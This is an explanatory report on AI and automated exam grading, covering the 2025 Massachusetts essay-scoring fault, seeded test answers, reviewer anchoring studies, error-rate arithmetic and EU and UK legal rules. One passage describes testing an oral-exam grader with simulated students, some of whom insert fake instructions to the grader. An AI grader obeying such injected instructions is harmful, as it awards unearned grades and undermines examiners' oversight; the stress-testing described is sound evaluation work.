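In summer 2025, an automated system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 essays in the Massachusetts school exams. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com article, reports that the essays came from 145 school districts and that the state blamed a temporary technical issue. A teacher at a Lowell elementary school noticed in mid-July that some scores didn't match the essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent in Lowell, reread three of them. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, but she thought it deserved a 6.

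The state had tested automated scoring years before. According to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Analyzing the Use of Automated Scoring on Next-Generation MCAS Essays* (2019), a pilot found very high agreement between an engine and expert scorers, and a larger study then rescored nearly 400,000 answers. Such tests are necessary, but they can't rule out a technical fault on a particular day.

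Humans also scored 10% of the essays in 2025 to check the system. The exam had about 750,000 essays, and a random 10% would have included roughly 140 of the faulty ones. Yet the state learned of the problem only after it sent preliminary results to schools and asked them to report discrepancies.

One possible explanation is that the human check was not random or took place before the fault. Another is that the errors were too few to show in the overall agreement rate. If humans and the system normally differ on, say, 10% of essays, 75,000 checks would produce 7,500 ordinary disagreements, and another 140 would hardly change the rate. But a gap between 0 and 6 is unusual, so someone who looked at each of the largest gaps as well as the overall rate would have had a good chance of finding the fault.

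A professional school can take two simple precautions against this. It can investigate every very large gap in an audit as a possible technical fault, and it can have software flag implausible results, such as a score of zero for a full-length answer. It should also let teachers see results before they become final, since in Lowell a teacher who knew the students' work spotted the problem.

### Seeded answers

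A school can also test a model by hiding seeded answers among the live ones, as NCBE does with validity responses for human graders. The main advantage over a random audit is that the school can choose what to test. For instance, failing answers may be rare in a random sample, but a school can collect 29 from earlier exams. If a fault makes the model pass one failing answer in ten, there is a 95% chance that it will pass at least one of those 29 and reveal the fault.

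Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, used a similar idea to test a typed oral exam at the University of Illinois. One model questioned the student, and another, hidden from the student, tracked the rubric and awarded the grade. For the test, a language model played 11 students. Five differed in how much they knew or how they revealed it, and six tried to cheat, for example by inserting fake instructions to the grader.

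At first, the simulated weak students showed too much knowledge, because the training data for the model playing them covered the exam topic. Challen and Zilles solved this by inventing a topic, the "Korvath Procedure", and giving the model only the information each student was supposed to have. After revisions, all 11 simulated students received the intended grades.

The system was still too lenient with real students. Eleven students on a small course made 41 attempts, none of which counted towards their grades, and the instructor reviewed no transcripts during the term. Afterwards, a different model regraded the 40 attempts that had received a grade. It agreed with the original grade on only 35% of them, and gave the top grade to two attempts, compared with 20 under the original system. Regrading with the original model produced similar disagreement, so the choice of model was not the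 main cause. The system had graded each conversation while it was under way, and had apparently given students too much credit for points that the interviewer had prompted them to make.

None of the simulated students had tested for this error. Challen and Zilles then added one who knew everything but volunteered nothing, and the system wrongly gave that student the top grade as well. Seeded tests find only the faults that someone has thought to test for, so a school also needs random audits of real answers, and it can turn each new kind of error into another seeded test. (The audit could not establish the correct grades, since the two researchers themselves agreed on only six of the ten attempts they both regraded.)

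Seeded answers are also poor at catching rare, temporary faults. The Massachusetts failure affected about one essay in 540. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the state would have needed around 1,600 seeded essays spread at random through the scoring.

### Checking again after a change

A school has to repeat these checks whenever the model or the prompt changes, even if the change seems minor. When Challen and Zilles revised only the rule for when the interviewer should stop asking questions, the grades of the weaker simulated students shifted. They fixed the problem before any real student used the revised version. Updating the model can do more damage, as Sunkavalli's comparison of essay scores showed.

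After a change, the school should first rerun the seeded answers and compare each new score with the old one. If it compares only the averages, a new false pass and a new false fail could cancel out. If the seeded answers show no problem, experts should grade a fresh random sample and the school should set the confidence threshold again. A confidence of 9 may not mean the same thing in the new version, and any conformal guarantee applied only to the old one.

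The school should also keep audit results from the two model versions separate. Suppose the model changes halfway through an exam, and experts find no serious errors in 118 answers from each version. Together, the 236 answers give an upper limit of 1.3% on the rate of serious errors in that exam. The new version's answers alone give a limit of 2.5%, which the school should use when planning the next exam.

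## What human reviewers do when they see a model's score

Review bands, confidence thresholds and audits flag answers for a person to review, but a wrong score still takes effect if that person approves it. Many proposals for model grading go no further than sending answers to a reviewer. Sapkota and Murshed, for example, leave the flagged scores to an instructor. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of handwritten university exams, found a correlation of 0.97 between the system's total scores and human ones, but concluded that the system should not replace the instructor for students near a grade boundary. Neither study tested whether instructors would catch the system's errors.

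Two habits can make review less effective. Anchoring means that a number people see first pulls their own estimate towards it. Over-reliance means that they accept the model's score without checking it properly. Both depend on what the reviewer sees and when:

- **Blind first.** The reviewer scores the answer, and then the software reveals the model's score. The reviewer's first score is free of anchoring, but the reviewer may still give up a correct score after seeing a different one.
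- **Score first.** The reviewer starts from the model's score and looks for a reason to change it. It is easy to slip from asking what the answer is worth to asking whether the score is defensible, and several scores usually are.
- **Score with a rationale.** The reviewer can check the model's reasons against the answer, which helps to expose invented claims. But the reviewer may read only the passages that the rationale mentions and miss a mistake elsewhere.

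Anchoring can leave a decision wrong even when the reviewer changes the score. Suppose an answer deserves 4 out of 10, the cut score is 6 and the model gives it an 8. A reviewer who would have given it a 4 unaided, but is drawn halfway towards the model's score, gives it a 6. The answer wrongly passes, even though the records show that the reviewer lowered the score by two points.

### Teachers who saw a wrong mark first

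The largest experiment used school exercises. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work that was worth either 8 or 2 out of 10 but had been marked 5. They randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or an algorithm and asked the teachers for their own mark. The task was easy, because a list showed which of the exercise's five parts were correct.

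| Fair mark | Mark shown | Average error left, "colleague" | Average error left, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The mark shown was 3 points out, and the teachers removed on average only 36% to 54% of that error. When the mark was too harsh, labelling it as an algorithm's increased the remaining error by 0.30 points after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the mark was too lenient, the label had no clear effect, but the interval was wide (−0.63 to 0.41).

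The lenient case matters more for a licensing exam, because an inflated mark can become a false pass. Teachers left more of the error in place when the score was too high, regardless of who had supposedly made the error. Anchoring may not explain all of this, since a teacher may simply dislike giving a 2. The experiment had no group that marked without seeing a score, so it can't separate these explanations. *Teacher Biases and AI*, a trial planned for 2026 and listed in the AEA RCT Registry, is designed to include teachers who mark without AI. The earlier experiment also showed teachers no correct marks, so it couldn't test whether they would wrongly change them, and it didn't measure how long marking took.

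The algorithm label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. A school's keenest users of AI may not be its best reviewers. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a belief that the algorithm was competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a human grader in both cases.

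### Scores that come with reasons

The evidence is somewhat better for real marking with a rationale. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a trial on an economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each item in the rubric, a system called FeedbackWriter highlighted the relevant sentences in the essay, judged whether the student had met the criterion and drafted a comment. The teaching assistants could reverse a judgment with one click, and they reversed 11.3% of them.

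To estimate how often the model, GPT-4o, was right, the researchers had one expert check 2,100 judgments on 60 essays. The expert agreed with the model on 84.6% of them, which implies an error rate of about 15.4%. The assistants reversed 11.3% of the model's judgments, so they corrected at most 73% of its errors (11.3 / 15.4), and only if every reversal was right. If a fifth of the reversals were mistaken, the assistants corrected 59% of the errors and made about 3% of the right judgments wrong. These figures are rough, partly because the expert may have made mistakes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the same expert hardly more often than GPT-4o did. The paper's average of 2.83 reversals per essay would also imply a total reversal rate of only about 8%, which would lower the 73% to just over half.

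The assistants said they made their own judgment before looking at the model's. They said the model tended to be too strict, but they preferred this because a criticism prompted them to look again. One assistant worried that if the model wrongly approved something, "I might skip over something."

*Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) found more direct signs of anchoring. Six experienced graders in Brussels marked answers from short, low-stakes tests, with and without help from GPT-5.1. The model scored each answer five times, and the assisted graders saw the highest score with a rationale. Their scores were typically closer to the model's than unaided scores were, but the average gap stayed about the same because they departed sharply from the model on about 3% of answers. This suggests that reviewers notice large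 errors and let smaller ones stand.

The Brussels study also shows why agreement between a reviewer and a model is poor evidence of quality. On one question, two unaided graders agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.70, while each agreed with the model at 0.87 after seeing its score. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues treat such figures as a sign that assisted grading works well, but graders who approved every score would have reached 1. Without an independent reference score, the study can't show how many errors the graders corrected or introduced.

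Some earlier experiments found that people and software graded better together. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), experts' QWK rose from 0.71 to 0.77 when they saw a model's feedback, while the model alone reached 0.73. *Generative Grading* (2019) tested a system that predates today's language models. For each program being graded, it showed graders a similar one that already had feedback, along with the differences between the two. Graders with this help made 3 errors in 30, compared with 8 for unaided graders, but chance could easily explain the gap.

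### Reviewers who judge first

Judging first prevents anchoring only if the reviewer can judge well. The best example comes from a related task, classifying exam questions by the kind of thinking they require. Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, asked four experienced health professors in Brazil to classify 30 questions each. For half of the questions, the professors wrote down their own classification, then saw the model's and chose a final one. They followed the model 75.2% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right only 29.4% of the time, so they probably replaced correct classifications more often than they fixed wrong ones.

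Lopes and colleagues attribute the low success rate of the professors' overrides to overconfidence, but it could also arise because the model is better than the reviewer. In an earlier test, the model was right on 95% of questions. Suppose a professor is right on 80%, and the professor's errors are independent of the model's. The professor would be right and the model wrong on 4% of questions, and the reverse would be true on 19%. If the professor overrode the model at every such disagreement, only 4 in 23 overrides, or 17%, would be right. The sample was tiny, with at most about 30 overrides, and the professors had no training in how to use the tool. The result is still a warning to schools that plan to have junior staff review a strong model.

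### How many errors survive review

The number of errors left depends on both the trigger that selects answers and the people who review them. Suppose a model grades 1,000 answers and gets 80 seriously wrong. The trigger flags 60 of those, and reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see. They correct 42 and leave 38, of which 20 were never flagged and 18 got past a reviewer. In general:

errors left = E × (1 − s × c)

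where E is the number of serious errors, s is the share that the trigger flags and c is the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct.

| Change | Errors flagged | Corrected | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 42 | 38 |
| Trigger flags 85% of errors instead of 75% | 68 | 47.6 | 32.4 |
| Reviewers correct 80% instead of 70% | 60 | 48 | 32 |
| Perfect trigger, same reviewers | 80 | 56 | 24 |
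| Same trigger, perfect reviewers | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Both reach 90% | 72 | 64.8 | 15.2 |

In this case, better reviewers help slightly more than a better trigger. The two rates multiply, so adding a percentage point to the lower one raises the product more. If the trigger compared two models that share most of their errors, it might flag only 20% of those errors, and improving it would help far more than training the reviewers.

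The calculation so far leaves out correct scores that reviewers change to wrong ones. Suppose the trigger flags 300 answers, 240 of them correctly scored, and reviewers turn 5% of those 240 into serious errors. That adds 12 errors, for a total of 50. If the school loosens the trigger so that it flags 500 answers and catches 72 of the 80 errors, reviewers correct about 50 and leave about 30. They also introduce errors into about 21 of the 428 correct scores, so the total is 51, no better than before despite 200 more readings. If the extra work also tired the reviewers and their correction rate fell to 60%, the total would be 58.

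A more accurate trigger avoids this problem, as do reviewers who change fewer correct scores to incorrect ones. A school therefore needs to measure both kinds of reviewer error, but most experiments on assisted grading report neither directly.

### Hiding the score

In a high-stakes exam, it is safest for reviewers to mark flagged answers without seeing the model's score. Software can then compare the two scores and reveal the model's rationale only if they differ, and a second expert can settle any remaining disagreement. Reviewers should also receive some unflagged answers, because if they know that every answer was flagged, they can infer something about the model's score.

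Marking only the flagged answers blind takes less time than open review of every answer. If unaided marking takes one unit of time per answer, blind marking of 300 flagged answers takes 300 units, while open review of all 1,000 would take about 770, based on the 23% saving in Brussels. Open review might also let reviewers find the 20 unflagged errors, but a random audit can estimate how common those are without showing anyone a score. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues similarly had assistants mark a random subset blind to check whether the model's score was a reliable anchor.

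A lighter version is in use in British colleges and universities. *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) draws on a year-long pilot by Jisc, which provides digital services to the sector. Staff found that the model's feedback steered them, and some risked only glancing at the work before clicking "next". Jisc recommends "dual marking", in which the marker reads the work and makes notes before seeing the model's feedback. This is sensible, but Jisc reports no error rates from the pilot. The Michigan assistants who said they judged first still left at least about a quarter of the model's errors in place, so software that withholds the score until the marker has entered one would be better.

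The model's prompt should not include the human score either, because a model given that score is no longer an independent check. When Grévisse included the teacher's grade in GPT-4's prompt, the median gap between the two grades fell from 17% of the available marks to zero.

### Seeded errors, written reasons and the power to override

A school can insert answers with deliberately wrong scores to find out whether reviewers notice, much as the Greek experiment did. This measures reviewers well as a group but poorly as individuals, since someone who catches 14 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Half of the planted scores should be too lenient, and the school must remove all of them before it releases results.

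It is unknown whether seeding also makes reviewers more careful. The nearest evidence comes from a classification task in a medical setting, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Of the participants who had been warned, 93% said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of the others. A warning takes little effort and is worth giving, but reviewers who notice some errors may still leave most of them uncorrected.

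None of the marking experiments tested whether reviewers do better if they must write down why they accept a score. The idea is reasonable, because in many systems approving a score takes one click while changing it takes effort. FeedbackWriter partly reversed this by leaving its comment boxes empty until an assistant chose or wrote a comment. But a reviewer can copy the model's rationale as easily as click "approve". Requiring reviewers to quote a line from the student's answer that the rationale did not quote would help.

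Reviewers also need the authority to change a score, and their changes need to affect what the student receives. The Michigan assistants reversed thousands of the judgments that fed into the scores, but moved the highlighted passages only 11 times, because moving them changed nothing the student received. The results from Brazil are a reason to check overrides as well as approvals, and a second expert could read a sample of both. If the school checks only overrides, reviewers can avoid scrutiny by approving every score.

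### Whether careful review saves time

Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, gives the example of an instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each. The instructor reads 75,000 words and writes 10,000. If a model drafts the feedback, a conscientious reviewer still has to read the 75,000 words, plus the model's 10,000. The reviewer saves only the difference in time between writing feedback and checking it, and can save more only by reading less of the students' work.

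The time saved by assisted grading varied across the trials. It was about 23% faster on short maths answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 41%, though two graders were slower the first time they used it. The Michigan assistants saved no time on essays. In the 2019 programming experiment, average time fell from 1,130 seconds to 507 because graders could concentrate on how one program differed from another. A similar shortcut might work for short clinical answers but would not for legal essays.

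Reviewers' impressions are a poor guide to whether a system saves time or catches errors. The Michigan assistants said the system saved time, but the logs showed no saving. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Satisfaction surveys, such as the instructors' ratings in *CoGrader* (2025), can't settle either question.

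Schools therefore have to limit reviewers' workload rather than wait for complaints. The experts who set the standard in Brazil reported serious mental fatigue from analysing 200 questions, and the researchers cut the next set to 50. That doesn't establish a safe limit for exam answers, but a school could find its own by checking whether reviewers catch fewer seeded errors as a session goes on. It can also look for approvals that come too quickly. A 1,500-word essay takes six minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer who approves it after 40 seconds can't have read it all. Buehler (2025) argues in *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers* that AI in effect gives poorly paid teaching assistants a raise, and a marker paid per script has a strong incentive to approve scores without checking them.

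### Keeping reviewers calibrated

People who review mainly difficult cases need more than initial training. They see few clear passes or fails, so they may gradually forget what ordinary work looks like and start to judge each answer against other hard ones. They also come to expect errors as often as they see them. In the worked example, 20% of the flagged answers had serious scoring errors, compared with 8% of all answers, so a reviewer used to flagged answers may be too ready to change correct scores in a random audit.

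The remedy is to keep mixing in validity responses of ordinary difficulty and have reviewers mark them blind. The Michigan course held weekly calibration meetings, but its assistants still varied considerably when they marked without the model. They were more consistent with one another when they used it. That could mean they followed the rubric better, as some of them believed, or that they were all anchored to the same scores. To find out which, a school has to compare the assistants' scores with those of experts who have not seen the model's.

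None of these experiments followed graders for long enough to show whether grading skill declines when models do the routine marking. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that over-reliance is less dangerous among experts because they retain the skills to spot errors. That protection would weaken if they stopped practising. FutureEd describes a classroom experiment in which teachers' access to an AI tool was followed by lower achievement among the weaker teachers' students, but the cause is unknown and the study was about teaching, not marking.

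The risk is probably greatest for new graders, who may never learn to grade well on their own. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, novices graded at the level of experts when they had the model's feedback. This does not show that they could do so without the feedback, or that they could recognise when the model was wrong. A school that trains reviewers only on assisted marking could end up with reviewers who match experts only when the model is right. Schools would be prudent to have every reviewer regularly mark a full range of answers unaided, and to let new graders review a model's scores only after they have met the standard on their own.

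## What law and professional bodies require, and how students appeal

Reviewers who approve scores without checking them leave errors in place. They may also weaken the school's legal position, because several laws apply differently depending on whether a person really made the decision. As of December 2026, few binding rules deal specifically with AI grading. General data protection law applies in the EU and the UK, and England's exam regulator forbids using AI as the only marker for the qualifications it oversees. The EU has passed detailed rules that cover AI grading, but they don't apply until December 2027. Professional bodies and universities mostly address AI grading through policies, which they can change.

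### Grading under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists these by purpose and includes systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the list. They are not binding, but national authorities will probably take them seriously. For grading, they mainly ask whether the result counts:

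| What the system does | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Proposes grades for exam answers that count towards a final result | High-risk |
| Gives feedback on practice work that never counts | Not high-risk |
| Reports on practice work, and teachers use the reports to decide grades | High-risk |
| Calculates an average from existing grades | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Looks for unusual patterns in examiners' marking, which a person then investigates | Exempt |

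First-pass scoring of a professional exam is therefore high-risk even if faculty confirm every mark. The law firm Freshfields reads the guidelines the same way. Human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class, although it can help show that the system does only limited or preparatory work.

The last row of the table may not cover a model that checks each human mark. In the Commission's example, software tracks how instructors grade over time and flags one who suddenly gives low grades for work that used to earn high ones. A model acting as a second marker scores each student's answer, and so evaluates the student. The Act also denies the exemptions to any system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their performance. A school that assumed a checking model was exempt would be taking a risk.

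It is also unclear whether the rules cover a body that licenses graduates but does not teach. The guidelines limit this part of the list to systems used within educational and vocational training institutions or "in the context of" them. They mention qualification decisions as one use of an evaluation, which suggests that licensing exams are included, but their grading examples all involve schools and teachers. The e-Assessment Association, a trade body, argues in *Not all AI in assessment is high risk* that the final guidance should draw on evidence from organisations that already run digital exams.

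The high-risk duties were due to apply to grading from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private dental school that started using a grading system in autumn 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, and probably should, because scores can shift substantially between versions.

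Once the duties apply, the company that provides the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be made aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Under Article 26, the school must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires blind marking or sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A school could probably comply with the wording by showing reviewers the model's score first, despite the evidence that such reviews leave many errors uncorrected.

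A school that writes its own grading prompt for ChatGPT or Claude may have many more duties, because the Act treats anyone who adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk purpose as its provider. The school could then have to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation and formally assess whether the system complies. Many of the experiments with AI grading used a general-purpose model with a self-written prompt.

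Two parts of the Act already apply. Schools must support their staff in learning about AI, a duty that the July 2026 regulation softened from ensuring that staff know enough. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that infer emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission understands the ban to cover inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. It would probably cover a system that judged from a nursing student's face whether they felt compassion, but not one that checked a transcript for a question about pain.

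### When a decision is "solely automated"

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Failing a licensing exam clearly does, while a weekly quiz mark normally would not. The law allows exceptions if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. The first two would be hard for a school to use, because students can't freely refuse their own examiner and people are able to do the marking. (The Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so schools should check the current text.)

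Token review by a person does not take a decision outside Article 22. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice makes nominal review riskier still. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By analogy, a model's score could legally count as the decision if examiners nearly always adopt it, even though an examiner signs the result.

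The judgment set no percentage of scores that reviewers must change, and that percentage would be a poor test of human oversight because reviewers should seldom change the scores of a very accurate model. A school would have better evidence if its records showed that reviewers read the answers, had the power to change the scores, and caught most of the errors planted to test them.

The UK has loosened its version of the rule. In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. Organisations can now automate most decisions with significant effects if they tell the person affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

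These safeguards apply only if the decision was made without "meaningful human involvement". A student whose exam was marked entirely by a model therefore has a right to human intervention, but if a reviewer clicked "approve" after a few seconds, the student may be told that a person has already been involved and would have to argue that the involvement was not meaningful.

### England's ban on AI as sole marker

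Ofqual, which regulates about 240 organisations that award school and vocational qualifications in England, told them in September 2023 that AI must not be the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explains that its rules require human judgement in marking, and that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make results unfair. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that the legal basis is Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who makes judgements about a learner's attainment, which excludes a model. Gateway, an awarding body, applies the rule to work that colleges mark themselves as well as to its own marking.

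It is less clear how much of the marking a person must do. Joanna Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, rules out AI as the "sole mechanism" for determining a mark in one place and as a "sole or primary marker" in another. If a model scores every answer and people review only some of them, the model is the sole marker of the rest, so the arrangement fails on either wording. If a person reviews every answer, the model is arguably still the primary marker, which the second wording rules out. Williamson leaves open how much human involvement accountability requires, calling it a key regulatory question.

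Williamson is more positive about AI that checks human marking. Williamson also finds no general case that AI marks are valid in high-stakes qualifications, and wants evidence for each qualification, its candidates and its types of question. This is sensible because the same model's accuracy varies a lot between exams.

Some awarding bodies have added rules for the colleges that teach their courses. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* requires assessors to review and critically evaluate the AI's output and holds them fully accountable for the marks. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* sets requirements under four headings, including accuracy and transparency, and lists them separately from examples of good practice.

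Ofqual does not regulate university degrees, so its ban does not cover medical, dental, nursing or law schools. The ban does apply to some vocational routes into a profession, such as diplomas for dental nurses.

### Academic judgement in university complaints

Students in England and Wales can take complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) after they have finished their university's own procedures. The Higher Education Act 2004 stops the OIA from considering matters of academic judgement, so a student can't ask it to decide that an essay deserved a higher mark. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), an October article on a higher education policy site, argues that AI marking could weaken this protection. The argument runs as follows:

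1. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. A decision does not qualify just because an academic made it.
2. The protection therefore depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view.
3. Whether that happened is a question of fact, and the OIA can examine facts and the fairness of the process.
4. If a model scores first and the academic merely signs, there may be no expert view to protect.

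The third step seems right, because the rule that lets a university refuse to debate whether an essay deserved 58 or 62 doesn't let it withhold who marked the essay.

The fourth step depends on what the reviewer did. An expert who reads an essay, considers the model's score and agrees with it has still formed a view. Human second markers often see the first marker's grade too, and universities do not normally dismiss their judgement for that reason. The argument is much stronger if the reviewer approved a 1,500-word essay after 40 seconds, and it is hard to answer if nobody read the essay.

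In the closest case that Wonkhe describes, summarised in July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA sided with the university, finding it reasonable to trust the marker's account over the output of an AI detector. A university that officially used AI for marking could not make the same denial and would need to show what its marker had done.

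Even if the argument succeeds, the OIA would probably recommend that the university mark the work again rather than choose a new mark itself. But the university could no longer end the dispute by citing academic judgement, which would matter if hundreds of students raised the same complaint.

A university can't restore the protection for academic judgement simply by claiming it. One institution's principles for AI marking, published by Times Higher Education, make the human assessor responsible for every mark and rule out challenges to academic judgement. In England and Wales, such a policy would not stop the Office of the Independent Adjudicator from asking whether the assessor had exercised academic judgement.

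Universities differ widely in their policies, and some have hardly any. Imperial College London, which has a medical school, appeared to have no firm guidance on how far lecturers could use AI in assessment, according to the student newspaper article *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* (Daka, 2026). In Australia, the University of Melbourne allows AI to help staff evaluate work if they review its output and remain responsible for academic judgement, while the University of Sydney bars AI-driven marks in summative assessment. *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*, in Internet Policy Review, reports both policies and argues that a university should reconsider its approval whenever an AI update changes how students are assessed.

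### What the professional bodies have said

The US National Conference of Bar Examiners had not used AI in any live scoring by summer 2025, according to its chair, Scheer (2025), in *AI and the Bar Exam*. It promised to give jurisdictions at least a year's notice before using AI in live scoring, with a detailed account of what the AI would and would not do. Human graders were still the default in its May 2026 report.

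The promise is a policy, not a legal duty. NCBE made it to the authorities that run the exam in each jurisdiction, so candidates would depend on them to pass the notice on. NCBE also has guidelines on responsible AI, but the key principles Scheer lists are about exam questions written with AI, for instance that the questions should be legally accurate. Rules for scoring would need to cover other things, such as how many false passes are acceptable.

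In medicine, NBME's *Leveraging technology to keep assessments up-to-date, relevant and flexible without sacrificing quality* says that NBME is exploring automated scoring of patient notes and short answers. One difficulty is that a student may express "loss of interest in activities" as "no longer plays tennis". NBME sponsored a public competition on the problem, which ended in 2022, and made the results open source. This research doesn't show that a language model scores any licensing exam. Step 3, the last of the US medical licensing exams, has for many years used a different kind of automated scoring, in which a program built from experts' judgements scores how candidates manage simulated patients.

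Some general standards for professional schools would also restrict AI grading, although they predate language models. The UK's General Medical Council said in its 2015 standards that someone with appropriate expertise must carry out assessments and be able to justify their decisions. Under the General Dental Council's standards of the same year, examiners should have suitable training and professional registration, which a model can't obtain. These standards would be hard to reconcile with an exam that no person marks, but they don't specify how closely an examiner must check a model's suggestions.

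### A proposal for nursing exams

In March 2026, Kubota and colleagues published a more specific, non-binding Taiwan–Japan proposal for using AI in practical nursing exams (OSCEs). It combines Taiwan's preference for small, quick trials with Japan's national guidance and standard nursing curriculum.

The plan divides AI's work into five roles, so that permission for one does not extend to the others. A model may help students practise, play a patient, write cases, assist with scoring or analyse results. In the scoring role, it finds evidence in the recording, timestamps each piece and suggests a mark on the checklist. An examiner accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion, can record a reason such as "no supporting evidence", and gives the final score.

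Schools would introduce the system in three phases:

1. **Practice.** Faculty approve the prompts and rubrics, try to provoke unsafe output, and review failures on a regular schedule.
2. **Mock exams.** Some stations use AI and others do not. The school compares examiners' agreement, how long they take and how often they override the model.
3. **Limited high-stakes use.** Only stations with clearly observable behaviours qualify. Staff can shut the system off during the exam, and students have an appeal route supported by the logs.

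A school moves on only if the results meet limits it set in advance for reliability, fairness and workload. Kubota and colleagues also prefer to fix problems by changing prompts or rubrics rather than retraining the model, because a school can inspect and reverse those changes more easily.

The time-stamped evidence would be especially useful in an appeal. If the model flags that a student never asked about pain, anyone can check the recording. However, examiners see the suggested mark before they give their own, so higher agreement in the AI stations could simply reflect anchoring. The mock exams would be a better test if some examiners scored the same recordings without seeing the suggestions.

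### An appeal, step by step

Suppose a dental student narrowly fails an exam that a model scored first and a lecturer then reviewed. The law gives the student some of what they would need for an appeal, though less than good practice would:

| Step | What the law requires | What a school should also do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | EU and UK: information on how the school uses personal data, with more detail if a decision is solely automated. EU from December 2027: notice that a high-risk system is in use | Say before the exam what the model does and whether its score counts |
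| Scores and reasons | EU and UK: on request, the marks and examiners' comments that the school holds | Release the score for each rubric item, from both the model and the reviewer |
| Re-marking | EU and UK: human intervention, if the decision was solely automated | Use a new expert who has seen neither score |
| Records | EU from December 2027: system logs for at least six months | Keep the full marking record until all appeals are over |

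The right to see examiners' comments has a strong precedent in professional education. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled for Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The court held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. The same reasoning should cover a model's score and rationale. The right of access does not allow candidates to correct their answers afterwards. UK law exempts candidates' own answers from access requests, but not the examiner's comments.

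Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they received a particular mark. He warned that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker (Sky News, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026).

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a significant decision that harms them, and of the main elements of the decision. The postponement does not explicitly cover Article 86, but the article relies on the high-risk classification, so it probably has little effect before December 2027. A school can explain the rubric, the prompt and the rule that sent an answer to a reviewer. It can't be sure why the model gave a particular mark, even if the model also gave a rationale. The best reasons for a mark will come from a person who has marked the answer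 independently.

None of these laws requires schools to hide the model's score from the re-marker, but hiding it is the most useful safeguard in the table because it prevents anchoring. The school should give the re-marker a clean copy of the answer, mixed in with others that nobody has appealed, so that the re-marker doesn't know which one is under appeal.

The school also has to decide in advance what happens if the new mark is different. In the Ain Shams dental study, the typical error in one score was about 1.4 points out of 12. If an answer deserves 5 and the pass line is 5.5, a re-mark with that much error would pass it 36% of the time. Students who failed are the most likely to appeal, so if the higher mark always stands, appeals will create false passes. Re-marking the whole exam reduces the problem. For nine answers that each deserve 5, the chance of a false pass falls to about 14%,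 provided the errors are independent. A second blind re-marker would reduce it further.

A successful appeal may expose an error that affected other students. If the model marked one student down for non-native phrasing, it probably did the same to some students who didn't appeal. The school should look for similar answers and have experts re-mark them.

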